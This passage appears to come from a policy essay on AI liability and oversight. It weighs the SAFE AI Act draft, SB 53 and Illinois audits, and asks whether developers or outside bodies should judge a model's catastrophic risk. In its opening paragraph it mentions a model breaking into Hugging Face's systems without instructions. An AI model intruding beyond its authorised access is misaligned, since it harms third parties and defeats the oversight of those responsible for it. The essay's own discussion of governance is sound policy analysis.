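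The SAFE AI Act draft partly avoids the need to forecast a disaster by making developers liable after harm occurs. If a model broke into another company's systems without instructions, as at Hugging Face, its developer would be liable however small the loss. Liability gives developers a reason to make honest internal estimates, but it works less well for the largest harms, because a company may not have enough money to pay for a $200 billion attack. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of it wouldn't take effect for 18 months. California's attorney general and a state senator have since proposed their own "speed limits", in a bill described in CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

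### Developer judgement or an outside judge

The best argument for leaving the finding to developers is that they know the most. They have the unreleased model, the failed experiments and the records of how people misuse earlier versions. Ziosi describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is a way of collecting evidence in the meantime. Developers can also move quickly. OpenAI's view of Astra went from "may meet" to "meets" the Critical threshold in two weeks, and few agencies can reconsider a decision that fast.

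A company that expects a regulator to use every internal doubt against it will probably write down fewer doubts. Outside judges can also be opaque and hard to appeal against, as the June action showed, so moving the decision to a government department does not guarantee better reasoning.

The main argument against letting the developer judge is that it profits from the release while strangers bear most of the risk. Model B's expected loss was about $63 million a year, but its developer could pay at most $1 million for one misleading statement about it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it when the wording proved ambiguous, and judged whether the model met that interpretation. OpenAI may have been right each time, but no outsider with authority checked.

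Developers also know less than the argument for deferring to them assumes. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and shut it down before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Engineers have no special authority on what counts as "material", how much uncertainty the public should tolerate, or whether choosing a target amounts to human supervision, because those judgements don't depend on access to the model.

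Independent judges would be hard to find, because few people understand the subject and they move between employers. Of the people credited on the Carnegie report that Ziosi worked on, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser now works at OpenAI. An agency would need to pay well and restrict such moves, or it would end up relying on the companies' experts.

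Developers could keep making the finding while an outside body checks it, with the right to see the unredacted version, ask for the calculations and publish its disagreement. A reviewer with these powers would have caught most of the signs of a bad finding without having to decide whether any model should go on sale. Illinois's yearly audits are a step towards such review, though they test compliance and not whether the conclusion follows. Review alone seems too little when a model's own developer concludes that it poses a catastrophic risk, as with Model B. The case for requiring the developer to persuade someone else before release is much stronger then, because the developer has already conceded the danger.
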